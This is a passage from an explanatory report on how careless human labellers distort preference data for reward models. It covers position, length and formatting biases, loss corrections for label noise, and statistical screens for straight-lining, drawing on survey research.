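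The labellers' separate helpfulness scores make this third explanation less likely. Response 2 had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a similar difference. Someone who pressed the same preference button every time would not necessarily have given the second response a higher score. But stronger models and recency bias would probably both affect the scores as well as the preferences, so the scores don't help distinguish these two explanations. Randomly assigning responses to sides would have helped, because only a position bias could then have produced a consistent difference.

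Wang and colleagues think the difference is too small to matter much, and contrast it with position biases of 25% to 75% in AI judges. This seems reasonable if the sides were balanced, since a small position bias would then mostly add noise to the labels. But if both their explanations are true, the bias adds to the stronger models' lead.

### Length, formatting and other cues

If a labeller always picks the longer response, the reward model can easily learn to prefer longer responses, because its input includes the full text of each response.

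Suppose labellers judge 70% of comparisons carefully and pick the longer response in the rest. A response that 80% of careful labellers prefer then gets 86% of the labels if it is the longer one and 56% if it is the shorter one. The score gaps are 1.82 and 0.24, as though length alone were worth about 0.8 points. Unlike uniform coin flipping, this habit can reverse the order within a single pair. A shorter response that 65% of careful labellers prefer gets only 45.5% of the labels, and the longer response gets most of the labels whenever fewer than 71% of careful labellers prefer the shorter one.

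A few hundred preference pairs can teach a reward model to prefer formatted text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took 71,600 preference pairs and removed those that contained lists or bold text. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same text without it. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred a list to the same content without one 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, or about 500 pairs, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Chatbots also used more lists and bold text after training with the biased reward models.

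Five hundred careless labels would probably have a weaker effect than the added pairs did. Those pairs differed only in formatting, so each label clearly favoured the formatting. Two ordinary responses differ in many ways, and a label for the one with a list could reflect any of those differences. The researchers had also removed the examples that might have counteracted the bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar biases in existing reward models. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

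These correlations come from the rewritten pairs, not the models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, the imbalance was smaller. When only one response used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models amplified these small imbalances.

Neither study shows that the cues came from low effort. Some people like long answers, and some questions need them. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, but a longer answer may also have covered more of the question. For lists, the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs matched people's fairly closely. Distinguishing a real preference from a shortcut would require evidence about effort, such as an experiment that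 randomly gave some labellers less time to read.

A reward model's preference for length is not proof that its labellers preferred longer responses. In Wu's experiment, randomly swapping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. The swaps did not depend on length, but they may have weakened the evidence about content so much that the model relied more on simple features.

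Low-effort labellers may also use agreement with the user as a cue, since they can often spot it without checking whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the more agreeable response was preferred more often than the less agreeable one in three human preference datasets. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true.

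On false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's labellers received training and attention checks, which may have led them to put in more effort. They were also different people from Chatbot Arena's labellers, saw different prompts and chose among four responses. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

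### Whether the noise averages out

When careless labels are coin flips, a larger dataset only partly corrects for them. More labels reduce the random variation around the 71% share in the first example, but they do not move it back to 80%. The order of the responses becomes more certain, but the gap between their scores stays too small. If effort varies by topic, more labels will not correct the relative values of correctness and friendliness either.

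*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some support for the hopeful view. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted when 33.6% of the 300,000 training comparisons had a different label from the noiseless version, although the fit was slightly less tight. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. But they generated the noise with the Bradley-Terry model, which flips labels mostly on close pairs, regardless of side or format. The noise therefore resembles honest uncertainty more than satisficing.

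The same limitation applies to a finding by Gao and colleagues that different types of noise do similar harm when they occur at the same rate. They tested random mistakes, mistakes that are more common on close pairs, and random errors in a reward model's scores. None of these systematically favoured long responses. When labellers share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, each new batch of labels repeats the same error and the reward model becomes more confident in it.

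### What a different loss can repair

Developers can also change the training loss to allow for wrong labels. Label smoothing, a common method, treats every label as having a small chance ε of being wrong. Training then minimises (1 − ε) times the usual loss plus ε times the loss for the opposite label. This penalises widening a score gap indefinitely to fit one label, so it can limit how much the model memorises individual mistakes.

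But label smoothing adds to dilution rather than undoing it, because on average it has the same effect as adding more coin flips. With ε = 0.15, it turns the 71% share into 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.71, or about 65%, and the score gap shrinks again, from 0.90 to 0.61.

Other losses try to reverse the dilution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO, and the same construction works for a Bradley-Terry reward model:

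corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If each label has the same chance ε of being wrong, the subtraction cancels the effect of wrong labels on average. For the 80% pair, it recovers the original share: (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.80. But dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs two to three times as many labels. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

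The correction also depends on knowing ε. The guide suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real datasets, which is a wide range for this purpose. If the true value is 15% and the developer assumes 25%, the correction turns the 71% share into 92%. It turns the 84% share for the near-unanimous pair into 119%, which is impossible. Training would then widen that pair's score gap without limit.

A developer can try to estimate ε from the labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this with the same flip formula and notes that it works only for rates below one half. A dataset with 70% wrong labels looks the same as one with 30% wrong labels and the opposite preferences. The researchers also had to use comparisons held back from training, because estimates from the training data were too low.

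Honest disagreement makes ε even harder to estimate, because it can produce the same split as coin flips. The ceiling on the shares determines ε only if the data includes pairs on which all careful people would agree.

A single value of ε cannot describe labellers who favour long responses, because their errors depend on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a wrong label varies with features such as length. This loss outperformed the alternatives at every flip rate in tests on two datasets, where the researchers knew the true chance of each flip and could check the model's estimates. That chance is unknown in real data, so a correction for length could remove sincere preferences for longer answers along with careless ones.

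Methods that reduce the weight of suspicious labels or reverse them can bring only small gains. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces one that, in one setting, reversed between 27% and 85% of the wrong labels, with more success on clear-cut ones, and discarded at most 0.05% of the correct comparisons. Yet its relative error was only about 0.004 lower than that of an existing method that allows for noise. The researchers also tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer with careless labellers may not have.

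Other evidence suggests that changing the training method helps only to a limited extent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared reward models based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found that every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original, though this covers only one family of models. Gao and colleagues tried two standard ways of preventing overfitting: a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Neither repaired the damage, but removing pairs that a model had low confidence about did help with some types of noise.

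A developer who knows which cue a reward model is biased towards can add training examples that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include an unwanted feature, kept them as the rejected option, and trained reward models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people's choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which people did like and where the original models had already matched their preferences quite well. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which preferences are mistakes.

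None of these losses uses the labeller's identity. A developer who knows who made each label can give less weight to people whose work seems unreliable. They can also examine each person's labels together, which makes it easy to spot someone who chose the left-hand response 500 times in a row, even though each choice looks ordinary on its own.

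## Screening labellers by unvarying answers

Survey researchers have developed several indices for finding people who give the same answer to everything, and most of these work on preference data with small changes. Setting a threshold for too little variation is harder, because careful labellers also produce lopsided records by chance.

### Measuring how little the answers vary

Suppose a labeller scores one response from 1 to 5 on five qualities and gives 4, 4, 4, 2, 4. The table shows six common indices applied to this sequence.

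| Index | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Length of the longest unbroken series of identical answers | 3 |
| Modal share | Count of the most frequent answer, divided by the number of answers | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Within-person standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)), where x̄ is the person's average answer | 0.89 |
| Simple non-differentiation | 1 if all the answers are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
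| Mean root of pairs | Average of √\|xᵢ − xⱼ\| over all pairs of answers | 0.57 |
| Scale point variation | 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of answers at scale point k | 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32 |

*Straightlining* (Kim, Dykema and colleagues, 2019) compares all of these indices except the longest run, and calls the modal share "maximum identical rating". The indices can give different results because they measure different things. If the labeller had given a 3 where they gave a 2, the modal share would still be 0.80, but the standard deviation would fall by half, to 0.45. The choice of index can affect a study's conclusions. Kim and colleagues found that less educated respondents straight-lined more on every measure in two surveys, except on the standard deviation in one of them.

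Only the longest run depends on the order of the answers. Moving the 2 to the middle (4, 4, 2, 4, 4) shortens the longest run to two and leaves the other five values unchanged.

The mean root of pairs is awkward for screening because each person's score depends on who else took part. According to its documentation, the R function *resp_nondifferentiation* rescales this index between the lowest and highest values in the sample, so that 1 means the most straight-lining. In an example from CRAN's *Getting started with resquin*, an R tutorial, a respondent who answered 1, 2, 1 scores 1, because nobody with complete answers varied less.

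Researchers who agree on what to measure still have to choose how strict to be. *From Willingness to Practice*, a survey of primary school teachers, excluded 29 of its 341 respondents because they gave the same answer to all 42 items. Of those 29, 27 chose the midpoint every time. The survey also tried a stricter rule, removing anyone whose longest run of identical answers covered at least half of the questionnaire, which would have excluded 46 respondents.

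### Left, right and ties

To apply these indices to pairwise preferences, a developer needs to know who made each choice, which side the chosen response was on, and the order in which the labeller saw the pairs. Many datasets lack some of this information. For example, a file that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response doesn't record which side each one appeared on.

With only two options, most of the indices become different ways of writing the same number. If a labeller chooses left with a share p, the scale point variation is 2p(1 − p) and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). A developer can therefore use the share of left choices and ignore both. The order of the choices still adds something. Consider ten choices:

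L L L R L L L L R L

The left share is 80% and the longest run is four. The labeller switches sides four times out of nine, close to the half one would expect from a careful person when the sides are random. Someone who strictly alternates has a left share of 50% but switches all nine times.

Ties complicate the calculation of a labeller's left share. Suppose a labeller declares 60 ties, chooses left 36 times and chooses right four times. Their left share is 36% of all comparisons but 90% of the comparisons where they chose a side. The 90% figure is more useful for finding a position habit. The developer can look at the share of ties separately, but a high share is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how similar the responses were.

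If the platform assigns the sides at random for every comparison, a labeller's preferred response is equally likely to appear on the left or the right. A labeller with no position bias therefore chooses left with a probability of one half, whatever their tastes, which provides a benchmark for the share of left choices. Rating scales have no such benchmark, since someone may sincerely give most responses a 4.

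### What 80% means after ten comparisons and after fifty

A simple screening rule flags anyone who chooses the same side in at least 80% of comparisons. How often it flags careful labellers depends heavily on how many comparisons they have done.

With random sides and no position bias, each comparison is like a coin flip, and the number of left choices follows the binomial distribution:

P(k left choices out of n) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

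After ten comparisons, the rule flags anyone who chose the same side at least eight times. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k left choices among n comparisons, then C(10, 8) + C(10, 9) + C(10, 10) = 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have at least eight lefts, or 5.5%. The same number have at least eight rights, so the rule flags 10.9% of careful labellers.

After 50 comparisons, the rule requires at least 40 choices on one side. Of the 1.126 quadrillion possible sequences, about 13.4 billion have 40 or more lefts. Including those with 40 or more rights doubles the count, which gives a probability of 0.000024, or about 1 in 42,000.

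This happens because the left share varies less as the record gets longer. Its standard deviation after n comparisons is 1/(2√n), which is 16 percentage points for ten comparisons and 7 for 50. A share of 80% is therefore 1.9 standard deviations from an even split after ten comparisons and 4.2 after 50.

Small differences in wording also matter in short records. A "more than 80%" rule requires nine out of ten choices to be the same, not eight, and flags only 2.1% of careful labellers. *Resquin*, by Kraemer, Eser and colleagues, shows a real case on this boundary from a German survey panel. One person rated their trust in ten institutions as 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. An "80% or more" rule would flag this person, but a "more than 80%" rule would not.

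A better method is to decide how often it is acceptable to flag a careful labeller, and then work out the threshold for each length of record. For an error rate α, the threshold is the smallest k for which

2 × P(k or more left choices out of n) ≤ α

The next table uses an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Comparisons | Careful labellers flagged by "80% or more" | Choices on one side needed at 1 in 1,000 | Longest run needed at 1 in 1,000 |
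|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |
| 20 | 1.2% | 18 (90%) | 14 |
| 50 | 1 in 42,000 | 37 (74%) | 16 |
| 100 | About 1 in 900 million | 67 (67%) | 17 |

Ten comparisons are too few for this error rate, because 1 in 512 careful labellers will choose the same side all ten times. The 80% rule is too lenient for longer records. It would keep someone who chose left 75 times out of 100, although far fewer than 1 in 1,000 careful labellers would do so. MultiPref's labellers judged an average of 225 pairs each, and for that many pairs the threshold falls to 138 choices on one side, or 61%.

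The thresholds for the longest run come from a similar calculation. In n coin flips, the expected number of runs of at least r identical results is (n − r + 2) / 2ʳ, and the chance of seeing at least one such run is no higher than this. The required run grows slowly, from 14 at 20 comparisons to 17 at 100, but a fixed run length becomes less meaningful as the record grows. Ten identical choices in a row are rare in a record of ten, but about 9% of careful labellers would have such a run somewhere in 100 comparisons.

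The chosen error rate should also depend on how many people the developer screens. Among 1,000 careful labellers, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about one mistaken flag, while the 80% rule applied after ten comparisons produces about 109.

The same approach works when labellers choose among four responses, as they did for Community Alignment. If the order is random, a careful labeller chooses each position about a quarter of the time. For a labeller with 67 comparisons, the dataset's median, a threshold of 31 choices of the same position (46%) would flag at most 1 in 1,000 careful labellers. An 80% rule would miss someone who chose the first response 75% of the time.

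These calculations assume that careful labellers have no position bias, which is probably too strict. Suppose someone reads every pair but has a slight bias and chooses left 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the threshold of 67 would flag about 9% of such people, compared with 0.1% of labellers with no bias. In long records, then, reaching the threshold is good evidence of some side preference but weak evidence of not reading. A model that estimates each person's bias could keep the useful part of their work.

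### Screens in use

Several published datasets were screened for unvarying answers, using quite different rules. In the four described here, people rated one item at a time on a scale whose options had fixed meanings, rather than comparing chatbot responses.

In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked users of a fashion shopping site to judge AI-generated pictures of people wearing particular clothes. Each questionnaire had 50 tasks, and the possible answers were "unnatural", "slightly unnatural but acceptable" and "natural". The researchers removed people who gave the same answer in more than 80% of the tasks. They also removed people who failed check questions with obvious answers, or who disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time.

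Together, these rules cut the dataset by 58%, from 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. The totals don't show how much of the reduction came from the 80% rule. Hirakawa and colleagues then dropped whole questionnaires with low agreement, which left 431,800 annotations.

Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but this is not evidence that the 80% rule worked, because one of the filters removed disagreement itself, as with HelpSteer2, so agreement had to rise. It is also unclear whether the researchers calculated the 0.550 before or after they dropped the low-agreement questionnaires. They report that 94.5% of the remaining questionnaires had agreement above 0.4, but dropping the low-agreement questionnaires should have left none at or below 0.4.

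Flagging labellers who give the same answer more than 80% of the time can be very safe for left-or-right choices but risky for ratings. For 50 answers, the threshold is 41 identical ones. If the options were randomly assigned to left and right, the rule would flag about 1 careful labeller in 178,000. But an honest labeller who would rate 70% of the pictures as natural has about a 4% chance of giving that answer at least 41 times in a random selection of 50.

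One way around this problem is to compare people with each other. In *XPASS-VIS* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), 145 people rated the beauty of artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos on a seven-point scale. Each person rated about 650 items, which took around 15 hours. The researchers calculated each person's modal share separately for the three types of item and flagged anyone whose share was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean for any type. They also flagged people who rated repeated items inconsistently or answered too quickly. Together, the three rules removed 16 people.

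Researchers can use this method without knowing how often a careful person would repeat a rating, but careless people raise the threshold. Suppose every careful person has a modal share of 30% and everyone else gives a single rating throughout. If 10% of people give constant answers, the mean is 37% and the standard deviation is 21 points, so the threshold is just under 90% and the rule flags all of these people. If 20% do, the threshold rises to 114%, which nobody can reach. In this example, the rule stops working once about one person in seven gives constant answers.

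Quartiles are less sensitive to extreme values than the mean and standard deviation. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* used them to set a cut-off of 16 identical answers in a row across 64 survey items. This method has a ceiling too. The researchers note that it could have flagged at most 24.9% of the sample. A developer who shuffles the sides doesn't need to compare labellers with each other in this way, because the benchmark of one half doesn't depend on how many of them are careless.

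Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, seem to have relied more on judgement. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer questions about shoppers' intentions, mostly on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no". They excluded workers who "overwhelmingly" favoured one option and published the answer counts of nine of them:

| Excluded worker | Answers | Most frequent option | Modal share |
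|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,844 | A | 66% |
| 2 | 5,048 | A | 67% |
| 3 | 7,644 | B | 72% |
| 4 | 972 | A | 65% |
| 5 | 2,924 | A | 72% |
| 6 | 368 | A | 78% |
| 7 | 1,360 | A | 68% |
| 8 | 740 | A | 63% |
| 9 | 100 | A | 60% |

An 80% rule would have kept all nine. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to low engagement. They may be right, but the modal shares alone don't establish it. In the final dataset, most workers leaned towards "yes" on 62% of items for one question and 72% for another, so a careful worker would also have chosen the positive options often. Comparing each excluded worker with careful workers who answered the same items would have been more convincing.

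Workers also needed a good record on the platform and had to pass a test with known answers before the researchers looked for one-sided patterns. Only 11 of 300 candidates passed the whole process.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) set the most cautious threshold in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*. Each participant rated 30 explanations of an AI model's predictions about football shots, and the researchers removed anyone who gave all 30 the same rating. They also removed anyone who failed an attention check or never marked any part of an explanation as wrong. These rules reduced the group from 175 to 149. Removing people for uniform ratings only when all 30 match makes mistaken removals less likely, but a careless participant could avoid this rule by changing a single answer.

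Chatbot developers keep most of their preference data private, so it is hard to know how often they screen labellers this way. The checks described for Community Alignment and HelpSteer2 rely on other signs, such as failed attention tests or low agreement. Outside researchers could calculate modal shares for Community Alignment if the released files record where each response appeared on the screen.

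### Who gets through

Screens for unvarying answers remove people who always press left but keep people who click at random, because random choices look like a careful labeller's when the pairs are shuffled. The two groups usually do a reward model about the same amount of harm. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* points out that indices based on long runs rest on the assumption that careless people give the same answer repeatedly. Researchers who expect random answers instead use indices that measure whether a person's answers are consistent with one another.

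Labellers who alternate between left and right choose each side half the time, so a rule based on modal share never flags them. Counting switches catches strict alternation, but not a pattern such as left, left, right, right, in which the labeller switches about half the time. Both patterns can be detected by their unusually short runs of same-side choices. Only about 1 careful labeller in 28,000 would complete 50 comparisons without choosing the same side three times in a row. Longer or irregular patterns are harder to find, and a developer who searches for many of them will eventually find some in careful work.

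A labeller who always picks the longer response also picks the left one about half the time, because the longer response is on the left in about half of comparisons. To find this habit, a developer would have to calculate how often each labeller picks the longer response. Even a careful labeller's share may not be close to half, since some people do prefer longer answers.

**Labellers who press one button only when tired** can pass a screen based on their whole record. Suppose someone judges 200 pairs and reads the first 150 carefully, choosing left 75 times. For the last 50, they read one pair in five and press left on the rest, which gives about 45 lefts. Their total is about 120 out of 200, or 60%, which is below the 1-in-1,000 threshold of 124 for that many pairs. Checking their longest run might not reveal them either, because their answers to the few pairs they do read can break it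 up.

Dividing the record into four blocks of 50 makes this pattern much easier to detect. Each block gives a careful labeller another chance to be flagged by accident, so the developer should use a stricter threshold for each one to keep the overall error rate at 1 in 1,000. The threshold becomes 39 out of 50 choices on one side, which the tired labeller's 45 would exceed. Shorter blocks could locate the change more precisely, but in blocks of ten, even ten choices on one side would occur by chance too often to meet this error rate. A labeller whose attention comes and goes every few minutes could therefore still pass.

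## Telling a meaningless constant answer from a real preference

A labeller who gives the same answer almost every time may be careless, or may mean it. Reuning and Plutzer argue that survey researchers often reason fallaciously that because satisficing causes straight-lining (giving identical answers), straight-lining is proof of satisficing. That inference would be sound only if straight-lining had no other cause.

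Identical answers often have a cause other than low effort. A teenager whom nobody has bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying, and a voter who wants a smaller state will probably say "reduce spending" about schools, parks and roads alike. Reuning and Plutzer call this valid straight-lining, which they define as giving identical answers to a sequence of questions while being motivated to read them carefully and answer truthfully. A dataset records the answers but not the motivation, so nobody can identify valid straight-lining from a row of answers alone.

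### Why better questions produce more identical answers

Reuning and Plutzer model a careful respondent in two stages. The person first forms a mental answer to each question:

mental answer = λ × T + ε

T is the person's true position, such as how satisfied they are with their life. The validity λ measures how strongly the question reflects that position, and ε is a random error that differs from question to question. The person picks the option whose range contains their mental answer. If λ is the same for every question and the errors are small, the mental answers are nearly equal, so the person picks the same option each time.

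Suppose someone has a true satisfaction of 2, where the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1, and chooses "strongly agree" whenever their mental answer is above 1. With λ = 0.8 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.7, their mental answers centre on 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and exceed 1 about 80% of the time, so the chance of five "strongly agree" answers in a row is 34%. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors to 0.5 raises the chance to 54%, and also raising λ to 0.9 takes it to 75%. These increases come from questions that measure satisfaction more reliably, with no change in how carefully the person answers.

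Reuning and Plutzer based their simulations on five real survey statements about life satisfaction, each with six options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people, 1,198 respondents (16.4% of the sample) gave the same answer to all five, so a screen for straight-lining would delete them all. The researchers then ran 500 simulations of 1,000 careful respondents. On average, 7.3% straight-lined. The share rose to 11.4% in simulations with smaller errors, 11.0% with higher validity and 16.3% with both.

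Because 16.3% is so close to the real 16.4%, they warn that a researcher who deletes straight-liners might be deleting mainly careful people. This probably overestimates how many of the straight-liners were careful. The real questions had an average λ of 0.74 and an error of 0.67, much closer to the simulation that produced 7.3%. At that rate, no more than about 40% of the 1,198 straight-liners would have been careful. The simulated positions also came from real answers, so a careless person who ticked "strongly agree" five times would have been simulated as a careful person who was very satisfied. Still, a screen works poorly if even a third of the people it deletes were careful.

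Deleting valid answers can also bias the results. Reuning and Plutzer used their simulated respondents to estimate how much past discrimination lowers life satisfaction. Deleting the straight-liners reduced the estimated effect by 13%. With the better questions, the estimate fell by 24%, from 1.79 points to 1.37, because those questions had produced more straight-liners to delete. Most of these respondents had strongly agreed with every statement, so deleting them removed many of the most satisfied respondents and much of the variation the estimate relied on.

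### Identical answers in real surveys

Simulations show that careful people can straight-line, but not how often they do. Schonlau and Toepoel provide some evidence from the Dutch LISS panel. In addition to the six grids where identical answers were implausible, they studied four where such answers were plausible. One of these four asked whether people had attended any of 11 kinds of performance in the past year, and someone who stays at home would truthfully answer "no" to all of them. In the first year, 14.5% to 46.2% of respondents straight-lined on these four grids (the abstract gives 15% to 40%), while fewer than 2% did so on each of the other six.

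If the same careless people straight-lined everywhere, they would account for at most 2 of the 14.5 percentage points of straight-lining on the performance grid, and the rest would be valid. But careless people may straight-line more readily where identical answers look reasonable, so this calculation could overstate the valid share. Straight-lining on the performance grid rose to 20.9% by the seventh year, and it is unclear how much of the rise came from real changes in how people spent their evenings.

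University graduates straight-lined less than people who had only finished secondary school on eight of the ten grids, but more on the other two, both about religion. A higher share of non-believers among graduates would explain that reversal more easily than carelessness alone.

Aarø, Fismen and colleagues (2022), in *Nordic adolescents responding to demanding survey scales in boring contexts*, studied 5,928 fifteen-year-olds in four countries. On a scale measuring a sense of unity, 22.8% gave the same answer to every item, and 18.4% did so on a well-being scale. They conclude that such straight-lining "does not serve well as a general indicator of poor data quality", partly because the straight-liners' answers to other questions correlated with one another almost as strongly as everyone else's. Those correlations should have been much weaker if these students had been clicking through the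 whole questionnaire.

Some of their results do suggest careless answering. The two scales were less strongly related to other variables among students who straight-lined, and those who straight-lined on one scale tended to do so on the other. On the well-being scale, the straight-lining rate ranged from 5.2% among Norwegian girls to 46.0% among Finnish boys, a difference that seems too large to come from well-being alone. The straight-liners probably included both careless students and students who meant their answers, and a student who hurried through one dull scale may have answered other questions properly.

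A Norwegian survey of older teenagers shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether identical answers were sincere. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* flagged 5.4% of respondents for long runs of identical answers. Their median completion time was 29 minutes, only slightly less than the 33 minutes for the rest. Among girls, worries about social media were more strongly related to anxiety in the flagged group, which included only 54 girls, than in the others. The stronger relationship may reflect sincere answers, but girls who ticked one column for the social media questions and one column for the anxiety questions could also help produce it.

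### How many flagged labellers are careless

The share of flagged labellers who are careless depends on how many labellers were careless to begin with. Suppose 5% of labellers are careless and 40% of those straight-line, while 3% of careful labellers straight-line validly. By Bayes' rule,

P(careless | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.020 / 0.0485 ≈ 41%

In an example pool of 1,000 labellers, 50 are careless, and 20 of those straight-line, giving the same answer every time. About 28 of the 950 careful labellers also straight-line. A developer who dismissed everyone with constant answers would dismiss about 28 careful labellers and 20 careless ones, and would keep the other 30 careless ones. This happens because careful labellers outnumber careless ones 19 to one, which outweighs careless labellers being about 13 times as likely to straight-line.

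These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 20% of labellers were careless, 77% of those flagged would be careless. That share would fall to 22% if valid straight-lining were as common as in Reuning and Plutzer's first simulation (7.3%), and rise to 95% if 0.1% of careful labellers straight-lined. A developer has little control over how many careless people a vendor hires, but can design the task so that careful people rarely give constant answers.

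### Constant in position and constant in content

Suppose two labellers each judge 50 pairs of responses. One picks the left-hand response 48 times, and the other picks the shorter response 48 times. Both have followed a simple rule 96% of the time. The first labeller's choices are constant in position, because they follow a place on the screen regardless of the text. The second labeller's choices are constant in content, because they follow the length of the response, whichever side it is on.

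Randomizing the order of the two responses helps distinguish a meaningless constant answer from a real preference. The response a labeller prefers will then appear on the left only about half the time, so a labeller who chooses the left response much more often than that must be choosing by position.

A developer could test both records as follows.

1. Confirm that the platform drew the sides at random for each comparison and recorded what the labeller saw. Each model's responses should have appeared on the left about half the time.
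2. Count the left-hand choices. With no position bias, a labeller would choose one side at least 48 times out of 50 about once in 440 billion records, so the left-picker is far beyond any reasonable threshold. The short-picker has about 25 left-hand choices, which is unremarkable.
3. Divide the pairs into those with the shorter response on the left and those with it on the right, and compare the left-hand choices in the two groups.
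4. Repeat the comparison for other visible features, such as lists, with a stricter threshold for each one as their number grows.

If the shorter response is on the left in exactly half of the pairs, the records might look like this:

| Labeller | Left choices when the shorter response is on the left | Left choices when it is on the right | Total left choices | Total shorter responses chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
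| Left-picker | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 48 | 25 |
| Short-picker | 24 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 25 | 48 |

Moving the shorter response from left to right makes no difference to the left-picker, but it almost completely reverses the short-picker's choices. The same comparison fits into one formula, using the logistic curve σ from the Bradley-Terry model:

P(left) = σ(β + w × d)

Here d is +1 if the shorter response is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. β measures the tendency to pick the left response, and w measures the tendency to pick the shorter one. The left-picker has β = 3.18 and w = 0, while the short-picker has β = 0 and w = 3.18. A developer can add a weight for every other feature of interest and estimate all the weights together, which helps when shorter responses also tend to have fewer lists.

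The left-picker's two right-hand choices allow a rough estimate of their effort rate η, the share of comparisons they read. Suppose they choose the better response when they read and always press left when they don't. The better response is on the right half the time, so they should choose right in a share η/2 of comparisons. Two right-hand choices out of 50 therefore suggest η = 0.08. The true rate could be higher, but a labeller who read a quarter of the pairs would have only about a 4% chance of choosing right two or fewer times. At η = 0.08, a developer needs about 156 labels to match one careful label, so these 50 together are worth roughly a third of a careful label.

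This estimate assumes that an annotator who reads the responses forms a judgement. If the annotator reads them but picks left on close pairs because the form has no tie button, the problem is the pairs or the form. A software error that records every click as "left" would produce the same pattern, so the software is worth checking before dismissing anyone.

Survey researchers use reversed statements for a similar purpose. If a grid contains both "I am satisfied with my life" and "I would change most things about my life", a sincere person has to choose different columns. In Reuning and Plutzer's simulations, reversing one statement reduced valid straight-lining from 73 in 1,000 careful respondents to fewer than two. Randomising the order of responses reverses about half of all comparisons. In the base-rate example, this could reduce the valid rate from 3% to 0.1%, the rate that gives a figure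 of 95%, provided careful labellers have no position bias.

Reversing the question also helps when labellers give numbers. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked people for the chance that one text-writing system was better than another, and suggest also asking for the chance that the second was better. The two answers should add up to about 100%, and their rule excludes anyone whose total exceeds 110%. Someone who typed 80 both times would fail, but someone who typed 50 both times would pass. So would someone who typed 20 both times, because the rule has no lower limit. They note that insincere annotators are harder to identify when the judgements are subjective, since no answer is plainly wrong.

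### The same problem in economics

Economists disagreed about how to interpret constant answers long before companies hired people to compare chatbots. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few attributes. For example, they might choose between seeing an unfamiliar doctor tomorrow and their own doctor next week. From these choices, economists estimate how much of one attribute people will give up to get more of another.

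Some respondents choose the option with the shortest wait every time, whatever else is on offer. Economists call this non-trading, or a lexicographic preference, because it works like alphabetical order, where the first letter settles the order unless two words share it. Many experiments also include a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Respondents who choose it fail a test of non-satiation, the assumption that people prefer more of a good thing to less.

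Researchers had been deleting both kinds of answer as irrational. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution because some answers labelled irrational may be rational. Someone might reject the cheaper of two otherwise identical clinics because they suspect that a low price means poor care. Deleting such answers can remove valid preferences, make the remaining sample unrepresentative and leave too little data for precise estimates. Lancsar and Louviere also point to evidence that random utility theory may be able to handle these preferences. The theory treats each choice as partly random, so it allows for an occasional odd one. The Bradley-Terry model can also rest on this theory.

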